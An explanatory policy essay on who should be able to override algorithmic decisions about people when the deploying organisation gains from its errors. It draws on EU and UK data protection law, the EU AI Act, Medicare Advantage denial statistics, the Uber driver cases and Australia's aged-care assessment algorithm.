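# Who should be able to override a deployed AI decision when the deployer has a conflict of interest

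## What overriding an AI decision means, and who can do it today

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or an hour of nursing care. The organisation using the system is the deployer, and the person the decision is about is the affected person. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", built the system and is often a different company. Overriding an AI decision means replacing it with another decision that takes effect. Usually the deployer holds that power over its own decisions, even where a mistake saves it money or a correction would expose it to blame. It then has a conflict of interest, because its stake in the outcome gives it a reason to leave some errors uncorrected. Some proposals would therefore give the power to someone outside the deployer, such as an ombudsman,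 an appeal body, a regulator or a panel of affected people.

An invented case helps to distinguish the different powers to override a decision. Ines is 84, lives alone and needs help to wash, dress and cook. Her local council used to pay for 14 hours of home care a week. This year an assessor visited and typed her answers into a form, and an algorithm that the council bought from a software company used the form to set a budget of 8 hours. (Australia uses a real algorithm in its aged-care assessments.) Two things went wrong, and each took three hours off her budget. The assessor ticked "climbs stairs unaided", which Ines has not done for years. The algorithm also deducts hours for anyone with an adult child in the same town, even if the child never visits, as is the case with Ines's son.

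Ines, or somebody acting for her, might want any of six powers:

1. To demand an explanation. The council tells her that an algorithm set the figure and which answers drove it. Her budget stays at 8 hours.
2. To have the case reconsidered. Somebody must look again and reply, and the reply may be 8 hours.
3. To substitute a new decision. Somebody sets the budget at 14 hours and the council pays for 14. Only this is an override in the strict sense.
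4. To suspend the system. The council stops using the algorithm for everyone, and its staff set budgets by hand until the order ends.
5. To order a redesign. The council or its supplier must take the deduction out of the formula.
6. To recommend any of these. An outside body tells the council what it ought to do, and the council may decline.

Reconsideration and substitution are easy to confuse. If a court strikes down Ines's budget and sends the file back to the council, the council has to reconsider her case, but it can decide on 8 hours again with better reasons.

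### One budget or everyone's

The mistake about the stairs is only in Ines's file, so correcting it raises her budget to 11 hours and changes nobody else's. The deduction is part of the formula. A reviewer who waives it for Ines brings her to 14 hours but leaves it in place for every other client with a child nearby. Suppose 300 clients lose three hours this way and 12 of them challenge the result. If all 12 win, the council can truthfully report that it corrected every error brought to it, even though 288 people still have the smaller budget.

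Suspending or redesigning the tool does affect those 288 people, but it doesn't make up for the months Ines has already spent on 8 hours. Suspension also removes the tool from cases it was getting right, and a redesign can introduce new mistakes. Correcting a case is therefore a separate job from correcting the rule behind it, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

In all these cases, a decision may be binding, meaning the deployer must carry it out, or only advisory. A recommendation that someone receive help with washing or dressing has no effect until the council accepts it. But advice can cover more than a ruling. An appeal body with binding powers may be limited to a single case, while a body that can only recommend may be free to criticise the formula, the supplier's contract and the assessors' training.

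### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The best-known right to challenge an automated decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a deployer makes such decisions on the basis of a contract or the person's explicit consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to express a point of view, contest the decision and obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) takes these safeguards as the starting point for its account of contesting decisions. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how to use the data. In Ines's case that is the council, so the article offers her reconsideration by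 the body that set her budget.

She might not get even that. Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so it does not apply if the assessor genuinely weighs the algorithm's figure before signing it off. Besides contract and consent, a national or EU law can also provide a lawful basis for automated decisions. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but not necessarily those listed in Article 22(3). A council that sets care budgets under a statute would probably rely on this basis.

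In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, that appeared to drop the change. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations on the final text would follow. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

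The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Deployers may now let a machine alone make significant decisions on most legal grounds, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards cover every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, including decisions under a statute. Ines would therefore be better placed in the UK than under Article 22(3), although the human who intervenes would still come from the controller.

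### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products, and it puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding who gets public benefits and services, so it covers an algorithm like the one in Ines's case.

*Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires developers to build high-risk systems so that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, or halt the system with a stop button. *Article 26* determines who gets to use these controls. The deployer chooses the overseers, who must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it remains free to organise its own staff and resources. The deployer must also suspend a system when it has reason to think that normal use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk,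 and must alert the developer and the market surveillance authority, the public regulator that polices AI products. A council that deploys a money-saving tool is therefore the first to judge whether the evidence against the tool is strong enough to stop it.

*Article 86* of the Act, in the Commission's text, lets an affected person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not provide for a review or a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this last condition may limit the article's practical effect, because the GDPR already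 contains an equivalent right.

Article 85 also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. Under the *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, as RGPD reproduces it, the authority takes the complaint into account in its surveillance work, which does not amount to deciding the complainant's case. Ines would have to allege a breach of the Act, and a care budget can be six hours too low without breaching it.

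People can already complain to the European Commission's AI Office about the systems it supervises directly, which are mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves and gives them a reference number. If a complaint falls outside its remit, the Office tells the complainant and may refer it to a national authority if they agree. Complaints about all other systems go to national authorities under each country's own procedure, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. A complaint about a council's care algorithm would normally go to a national authority.

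The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the dates on which these articles apply when it came into force in July 2026.

| AI Act article | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Overseers able to override or stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26 | Deployer picks overseers, suspends risky systems, tells people about the AI | Same dates as Article 14 |
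| Article 85 | Complaint to a market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explanation from the deployer | 2 August 2026 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The provisions on complaints and explanations apply from that date, but the Omnibus postponed the articles on overriding and stopping a system. In December 2026, someone in Ines's position can ask the council why it reached its figure, but the AI Act does not yet require the council to have anyone available who can reverse it.

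Even the right to an explanation is less certain than the table suggests, because Article 86 can be read in two ways, neither obviously wrong. The article covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers to the list directly and that legislators could have postponed the article too but did not.

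The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design doesn't change. The exemption covers a type and model rather than each individual copy, so a council could install a new copy in 2029 of a tool that its supplier first sold in 2026 and still have until August 2030, when Ines would be 88, to comply.

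### Colorado and California

American states have written similar rights into consumer law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required deployers to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later delayed the act's start from February to the end of June 2026 and, before that date, took up proposals to replace it. The 2024 text shows how an American legislature worded such a right, but it is not a reliable guide to what people in Colorado can claim today.

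California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. Businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, people can opt out of automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. In most cases, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. This gives the reviewer a power of substitution, but the business chooses the reviewer. The rules don't cover public agencies, so they would not help with a council's care budget.

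### Who the reviewer works for

All of these laws give a human some role in the decision, and that human nearly always answers to the deployer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in detail what good in-house review would involve. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* asks whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, whether their workload is capped, and whether the organisation records and analyses every override. It also warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system needing frequent intervention should not be in production. These tests are sensible, but when an overseer and a high-confidence system disagree, the checklist sends the dispute, where necessary, to senior management, who in Ines's council are responsible for the care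 budget.

The AI Act does contain one clear exception. Police who want to run face recognition or similar tools over recorded material, in a targeted search for a suspect, must obtain authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They may request it up to 48 hours late. If the court or authority refuses, Article 26 requires the police to stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The exception shows that an AI law can give an outside body binding power, but the Act does not do so for benefits, credit or hiring.

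Their stated reason for adding only a right to complain appears in *Recital 170*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, on the European Commission's site. It states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. Some remedies do exist. Courts can review public decisions, many countries have tribunals for welfare disputes, data protection authorities can investigate, market surveillance authorities can act against a system, and the EU's Platform Work Directive gives gig workers' representatives a role. But the recital offers no evidence that these remedies are effective.

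### Contestability

Researchers call much of this contestability, a term with a narrow and a broad meaning. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses the narrow one, which is finding evidence that a particular decision is wrong and should be overturned. It recognises three kinds of evidence. The first is an incorrect feature value, such as Ines's tick for the stairs. The second is overruling evidence that the system neglected, which would include a hospital letter about her falls that the form had no room for. The third is predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree about her. Huang and Grote take a similar view, and add that the affected person bears the burden of finding the error, while developers and deployers bear the burden of defending the model as a whole. The broad meaning, which Freiesleben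 and colleagues attribute to Moreira and colleagues, also includes risk analysis and accountability. Redress is broader still, because it includes compensation and guarantees that the harm will not recur.

The narrow definition works for the mistake about the stairs but is of little use for the deduction for adult children. Freiesleben and colleagues measure a decision against the decision-maker's own principles and set aside disputes about the principles themselves, so a council that sincerely believes in the deduction has nothing to correct. They also expect most disputes to end in negotiation between the individual and the decision-maker, which works only if the decision-maker follows its principles even when that costs money. The broad definition covers the formula, but a deployer could satisfy much of it with risk assessments and audit reports while Ines stays on 8 hours. Neither definition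 settles who decides when she and the council disagree about whether her evidence is good enough.

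## When the deployer gains from its own errors

If the council judges Ines's evidence, it has a stake in the outcome. Accepting the evidence would commit it to providing six more hours of care a week for as long as she lives at home, while rejecting it would have no consequences for the council unless somebody noticed.

A deployer has a conflict of interest over a decision when it owes the affected person a decision that follows some standard, such as a statute or an insurance contract, but would benefit from not correcting a decision that departs from it. The benefit can be money, less work or less blame. A simple test is whether the deployer would be worse off if it corrected a decision it knew was wrong. Having a conflict of interest does not imply misconduct, since a council that has one may still correct every mistake it finds.

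Many bad decisions have causes other than a conflict of interest, such as carelessness, which produces errors in both directions and which training reduces. The assessor who wrongly ticked "climbs stairs unaided" could as easily have made the opposite mistake and given Ines hours she didn't need. The conflict of interest shows up later, if the council looks for overpayments but leaves clients to find the underpayments themselves.

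Biased data produce errors that fall mostly on one group, but the deployer doesn't always profit from them. A lender whose model underrates women loses the interest that reliable women borrowers would have paid, so it has a commercial reason to fix the model.

Rationing is harder to tell apart from a conflict of interest, because it also saves money by refusing people. A council with a fixed care budget has to refuse somebody, since any hour it gives Ines is unavailable to other clients. If a lawful rule gives priority to people without family help, a smaller budget for someone whose son does visit is not an error, however much it saves. A council that is rationing honestly cares about wrongful refusals as much as wrongful awards, since both send care to the wrong people. It would lose only the fee by letting an accurate checker review its files.

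### The argument for an outside override

The case for moving the power outside the deployer has five premises:

1. Some errors benefit the deployer.
2. The deployer controls whether anyone finds them.
3. Its in-house reviewers absorb its interests.
4. Damage to its reputation and the threat of lawsuits do not cancel out the gain.
5. Somebody outside would decide better.

Someone who accepts the first four premises could still leave the power to override with the deployer, arguing that a biased expert makes fewer mistakes than an impartial outsider. American health insurance offers unusually detailed evidence on those four premises.

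### What a refusal is worth to an insurer

More than half of the people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, are in Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. For many costly services, the patient's doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval in advance, a step called prior authorization. The main study of insurers' refusals to approve care is *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). It concerns skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay.

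Medicare pays insurers a fixed monthly sum for each member, so they keep what they do not spend on care. The Inspector General concluded that they have "a financial incentive to deny [skilled nursing facility]-level care" and approve something cheaper, as quoted in *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* by the advocacy group Medicare Rights Center. The sums are large. In the government-run part of Medicare, a nursing-facility stay cost $16,000 on average in 2023, and a stay in a long-term care hospital $43,000, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by the health policy research organisation KFF.

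Some evidence suggests that insurers respond to the incentive. Healthcare Dive reported that for-profit plans denied more requests than non-profit ones, and that the Inspector General thought money might be part of the reason. But the two kinds of plan may also serve different patients. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that documents it had obtained indicated that insurers "sought ways to deny increasing shares of this expensive care".

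Insurers reply that they are rationing care. Their trade association, AHIP, pointed to an earlier Inspector General estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for care patients did not need, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. This is a fair point, and a high denial rate does little to refute it. Government-run Medicare earns no profit from refusals, yet it denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024, against 7.7% in Medicare Advantage, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The government programme requires prior authorization only for a few services prone to overuse.

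Comparing insurers by denial rate is also misleading. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance denied 4.2%. But Elevance's plans handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth's handled one, so the two issued nearly the same number of denials per 1,000 members (about 126 for Elevance and 128 for UnitedHealth). The incentive is real, but denial rates cannot measure how often insurers act on it.

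### What 1,000 denials reveal

A patient who appeals a denial goes first to the insurer that issued it, so the outcomes of appeals might be more informative. The Inspector General collected data for June 2024 from 19 insurers, which covered 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a nursing facility, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

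If patients appeal 180 of 1,000 denials, and the insurers reverse 171 and uphold 9, nobody reviews the other 820. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17.1% (171) to 99.1% (991), depending on how many of the unreviewed 820 were wrong.

The same calculation works for other services and for all services together. It cannot be done with the 2025 figures in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), because insurers did not have to publish how many people appealed.

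| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Possible share of denials that were wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% | HHS OIG |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% to 82.3% | KFF |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% to 77.0% | KFF |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% | KFF |
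| All services, 2025 (six largest insurers, non-urgent requests) | 12% | unpublished | 67% | unknown | KFF |

The two bottom rows have different bases, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% need not mean that insurers grew stricter on appeal.

The 95% may not hold for the 820, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Hospitals are more likely to spend time on appeals they expect to win, which would make the unappealed denials correct more often than the appealed ones. But some patients never appeal because they are too ill or have nobody to help them, and their claims may be just as good. Selection alone doesn't explain the differences between insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials in 2024, the lowest share of any large insurer, yet they also won least often, in 51% of cases.

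A reversal may also be based on new documents. Connole reported AHIP's claim that providers often submit information on appeal that was missing from the first request. In such cases the patient should have had the bed all along, but the insurer's first decision may have been right given the file it had. An insurer may also reverse a refusal it could have defended, to end the dispute. For both reasons, even 17.1% is not a firm minimum for the insurer's own errors.

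A better method is to check a sample of denials, appealed or not, against the rules. An earlier Inspector General study did this and found that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, McKnight's reported. That study covered many services in an earlier year, so its rate may not apply to nursing facilities. If 13% of the 820 unappealed denials were also wrong, the total would be 278 wrong denials in 1,000. If half were wrong, the total would be 581. Either total would be serious, and the appeal data are compatible with both.

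### How much of this is the algorithm's doing

These figures don't separate denials that software influenced from those that people made alone. Suspicion of AI centres on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that other insurers also hire. It processed half of the nursing-facility requests in the Inspector General's study and denied 14% of them, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

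*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined algorithms for managing claims. According to testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with the use of nH Predict, naviHealth's claims algorithm, and Axios (2024) also reported that denials increased as the company automated the process. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth relied on the tool improperly. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed to the rise, but the pandemic also disrupted care and approval rules in those years.

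*New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, goes further and treats the 97% as a measure of how often the algorithms of naviHealth and other contractors get decisions wrong. The figures don't support this. NaviHealth accounted for about seven in every twelve denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as the rest, insurers must have reversed about 92% of the other appealed denials. Whatever leads to so many reversals therefore also affects cases that naviHealth never handled.

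### Who gets to find the errors

An insurer gains from a wrongful denial only while the denial stands. In Medicare Advantage, the patient has to start the appeal. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, but that review doesn't help the 820 people who never appealed.

Outsiders can't easily see the pattern either. Medicare's administrators do not routinely collect data on denials by type of service. Insurers now have to publish some percentages, but an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals need not disclose whether it received any. The Inspector General recommended collecting data on each request, including which contractor handled it. The administrators neither clearly agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* lists the recommendation as still open.

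The Inspector General did get the data, though, which shows that the government can change an insurer's default control over whether its errors are found. An auditor with access to the files could find many of the hidden errors without the power to replace decisions. This weakens the argument for an outside override, at least where publicity would make the deployer correct them.

### Reviewers on the payroll

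The appeal figures look like strong evidence that in-house reviewers don't absorb their employer's interests. The reviewers who reversed 95% of the nursing-facility denials worked for the insurers. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the denials its members appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

KFF offers a less flattering explanation. An insurer's public star rating for quality suffers if it upholds a denial and the independent reviewer then disagrees. An insurer that expects few people to appeal may therefore prefer to concede to those who do. On this reading, the insurer's own reviewers are still serving its interests when they overturn a denial.

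Comparing Medicare Advantage with other insurance markets gives a rough test of automatic outside review, which neither Medicaid plans for people on low incomes nor federal marketplace plans have. In 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% on the marketplace. The Inspector General has suggested that the prospect of independent review may make Medicare Advantage insurers check their denials more closely. But the markets differ in many other ways, and UnitedHealth reversed 81% of its appealed Medicaid denials without automatic outside review.

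*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment on individual overseers in hiring and lending, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants. Some had no AI, some saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

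The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the discriminatory model they disfavoured them and began to disfavour Italian applicants too. But even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, they picked that person only about 55% of the time.

The finding about company loyalty comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests clashed with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers are weak evidence for a general claim, and the experiment could not test it because it did not vary whether an employer gained from the wrong choice. The experiment does show that adding a competent professional does not guarantee protection against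 a skewed system.

Sometimes a human reviewer does little to check the software's decision. Four drivers sued Uber under the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions after it removed them from its app for alleged fraud. Uber replied that software had only flagged the drivers and that members of its risk team had made the final decision. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that the team investigated each case by hand. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that the team's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. The court therefore treated the decisions as fully automated, reversing the lower court.

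Three of the drivers won on this point. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth lost because Uber had interviewed him before removing him, which made real human involvement plausible. The ruling depended on what Uber could prove about its process. It is good evidence that a company can describe a review it cannot prove took place, but the court made no finding that the team in Kraków shared Uber's interests.

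Symbolic reviewers can still be useful to the deployer because they take the blame. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the scholar Madeleine Elish, who compares such people to a car's crumple zone, except that they protect the system rather than a person. The document also lists common but flawed assumptions about human overseers, including that they have the authority to decide and "fitting intentions".

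### Whether lawsuits and reputation cancel the gain

A rough calculation shows how much an insurer would have to lose on each reversal before wrongful refusals stopped saving it money. Suppose that each wrongly refused stay would have cost it $16,000, and that patients appeal and win at the average rates. Of 1,000 such stays, the insurer eventually pays for 171 and avoids paying for 829. A reversal costs it only what it already owed, so to wipe out the gain it would have to lose about $78,000 more on every reversal, nearly five times the price of the stay. The real figure is lower, since the insurer may pay for home care instead, and a patient who goes home too early may return to hospital at its expense.

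Star ratings do not create this pressure if insurers can protect their ratings by conceding appeals. Political pressure may have had more effect. The Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, told Healthcare Dive that since 2024 insurers had dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across their markets, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. The subcommittee's letter to UnitedHealthcare contrasted such claims of progress with the Inspector General's findings, but those findings use data from June 2024, which are too old to test the claims.

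Uber's case shows how slowly the law can work. By October 2023, the company had still not given two of the drivers the information the appeal court had ordered in April. A court imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In a separate case, more than 170 drivers complained to the French data protection authority in 2020, partly about automated deactivation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority handled the case and fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026.

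Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate, noting that low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. A penalty of this size might well make other companies careful. But the fine came six years after the complaint and does not replace the drivers' lost income, for which a digital rights group is preparing a separate claim.

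### Why a biased expert may still decide better

A deployer that gains from its errors and faces no outside restraint may still be the best available decision-maker, because it knows more than anyone who might replace it. Economists have worked out when this is true.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which option is best. If the superior succeeds, she picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because an informed choice is better for her than a guess, even if it is slanted toward his interests. An outside reviewer who seldom learns the facts would similarly have the power to override but little real control.

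Suppose the right decision is worth 100 to the affected person and the deployer's preferred decision is worth 60. The outsider finds out the facts in 30% of cases and the deployer in 50%. If the outsider can override, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 60, or 51. If the deployer has the last word and the outsider decides only when the deployer hasn't found the facts, it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 100, or 45. The override therefore helps if it doesn't change how hard each side investigates. But people who expect to be overruled may stop investigating. If having the last word would lead the deployer to find the facts in 80% of cases, the expected value without the override rises to 54, and the override leaves the affected person worse off.

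Whether deployers behave this way is an empirical question. The Inspector General has suggested the opposite about Medicare Advantage, where the threat of an outside reviewer may make insurers check their own files more carefully.

Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), asks whether an uninformed party should decide after consulting a biased expert or let the expert decide. Suppose patients need between 10 and 40 days in a nursing facility, with every length equally likely. The insurer knows the right number and always grants five days too few. An outsider who knows nothing about the patient does best by granting everyone 25 days, which gives a root-mean-square error of 8.7 days, compared with 5 for the insurer.

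The outsider could ask the insurer for its figure and add five days, but the insurer would anticipate this and give a lower figure. In Dessein's framework, the insurer can credibly reveal only whether the patient needs more than 35 days. Knowing this reduces the outsider's typical error to 6.6 days, which is still worse than the insurer's. Patients would be better off with the outsider only if the insurer cut more than 8.7 days. Dessein also found that keeping only a veto over the expert usually makes outcomes worse, unless the conflict is extreme.

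This is a serious argument against giving override power to people who know little about the case, but it is much weaker when the outsider can get information from someone other than the deployer. A nurse who reads the hospital chart and is typically off by three days would be more accurate than the insurer in the example. Average accuracy also doesn't show who bears the mistakes. The outsider sometimes allows too many days and sometimes too few, while every error the insurer makes takes days from a patient and saves the insurer money.

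The deployer also does not always know more than an outside reviewer. The council has only a tick on a form to show whether Ines climbs stairs, so a reviewer who phoned her doctor could judge that better. But the council is better placed than a doctor or a reviewer to say how many hours other clients would lose if the deduction for adult children were waived for everyone.

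## Ombudsmen

Ombudsmen investigate complaints against public bodies or companies, free of charge to the person who complains, and can usually demand the organisation's files. In Ines's case, an ombudsman could phone her doctor about the stairs and also ask the council why it deducts hours for adult children. Many ombudsmen can open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, which would matter to the 288 clients who lost hours and never challenged the result.

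Ombudsmen differ in what they can do after they find a mistake. The classic public ombudsman makes recommendations. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman oversees federal agencies and, according to its *Annual Report 2023–24*, also handles complaints in a few industries, such as private health insurance and post. It can require an agency to produce documents, and it can report an agency that fails to act to the prime minister and Parliament, but it can't replace the agency's decision. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can replace a firm's decision. It may order a bank or insurer to pay a customer, and the order binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

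Public ombudsmen also tend to examine how an organisation reached its decision, and are wary of asking whether another decision would have been better. In England, Ines could complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which by law may not question the merits of a decision that a council made without fault. The ombudsman would easily find fault with the wrong tick for the stairs, but might let the deduction stand if it was lawful and the council had adopted it properly.

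### An algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

A real system in Australia closely resembles the one in Ines's case. Since November 2025, the government has used a rules-based algorithm in its Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care to fund for an older person, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the national audit office (ANAO). An assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers. The algorithm bases the funding classification on what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex. A second algorithm then sets the person's priority, and an official called an assessment delegate signs off on the result.

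Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors were promised an override function in early guidance, but the government removed it before the tool went live. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that assessors could still depart from the algorithm to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. For continuing help at home, they had to accept its classification and could not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4. The override button stayed in the software, with a prompt for a reason, and the department planned to monitor who used it.

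At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and that the human decision is "to run the algorithm", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors can type notes into the tool, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The notes go into a support plan, which helps the person use the funding but doesn't change the amount. If Ines's assessor had written that she falls on the stairs, her budget would have been the same.

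### The department's reasons

The department mainly argued for consistency. Greg Pugh, another official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs had received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors had approved about 20% to 25% of home care packages at the highest level in 2024–25, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, argued in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026) that the rules "have to be the same for everyone". The department has also argued that a standard method shares out limited funds more fairly.

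The gap between 25% and 60% is too wide to dismiss. Some of it may reflect real differences in need between places, but some probably came from assessors applying different standards, and an override could bring that inconsistency back. The department's other figure, A$4 billion of unspent package money, is weaker evidence. Pugh cited it as a sign that some people had received more than they needed, and Garbutt-Young, in *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt*, describes it as money wrongly allocated. But people also leave care money unspent when they can't find a provider or are saving it for a month when they need more care.

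An algorithm can also be consistent but wrong if it gives the same inadequate budget to everyone with the same answers. Hal Swerissen, a public health professor, told SBS News that standard procedures were welcome but some errors were inevitable, and that assessors should be able to override the algorithm when they think it has made one. The department could have kept most of the consistency by requiring a written reason for each override, which its software already recorded, and auditing assessors who used overrides unusually often.

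The department had a financial interest in the outcome because it pays for the care. Officials told senators that the government removed the override through the 2024–25 Budget process, as The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* also reports. This doesn't prove that the aim was to save money. Without an override, assessors can't raise a classification that is too low or lower one that is too generous, and nobody has published figures on which error is more common.

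### What the trial data could show

In October 2025, officials had a prepared reply to the question of how they knew the algorithm would get the right answer without clinical judgement. The reply was that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. Those data came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. The department had hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, and its report is among the released papers.

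Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work "alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25. It did not examine whether the data were fit for a system without a human decision-maker, which it described as out of scope. It treated the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision as an important limit on its opinion. It understood that the department would test the model substantially before deciding how far humans would keep final responsibility, and it urged the department not to rely on the review alone.

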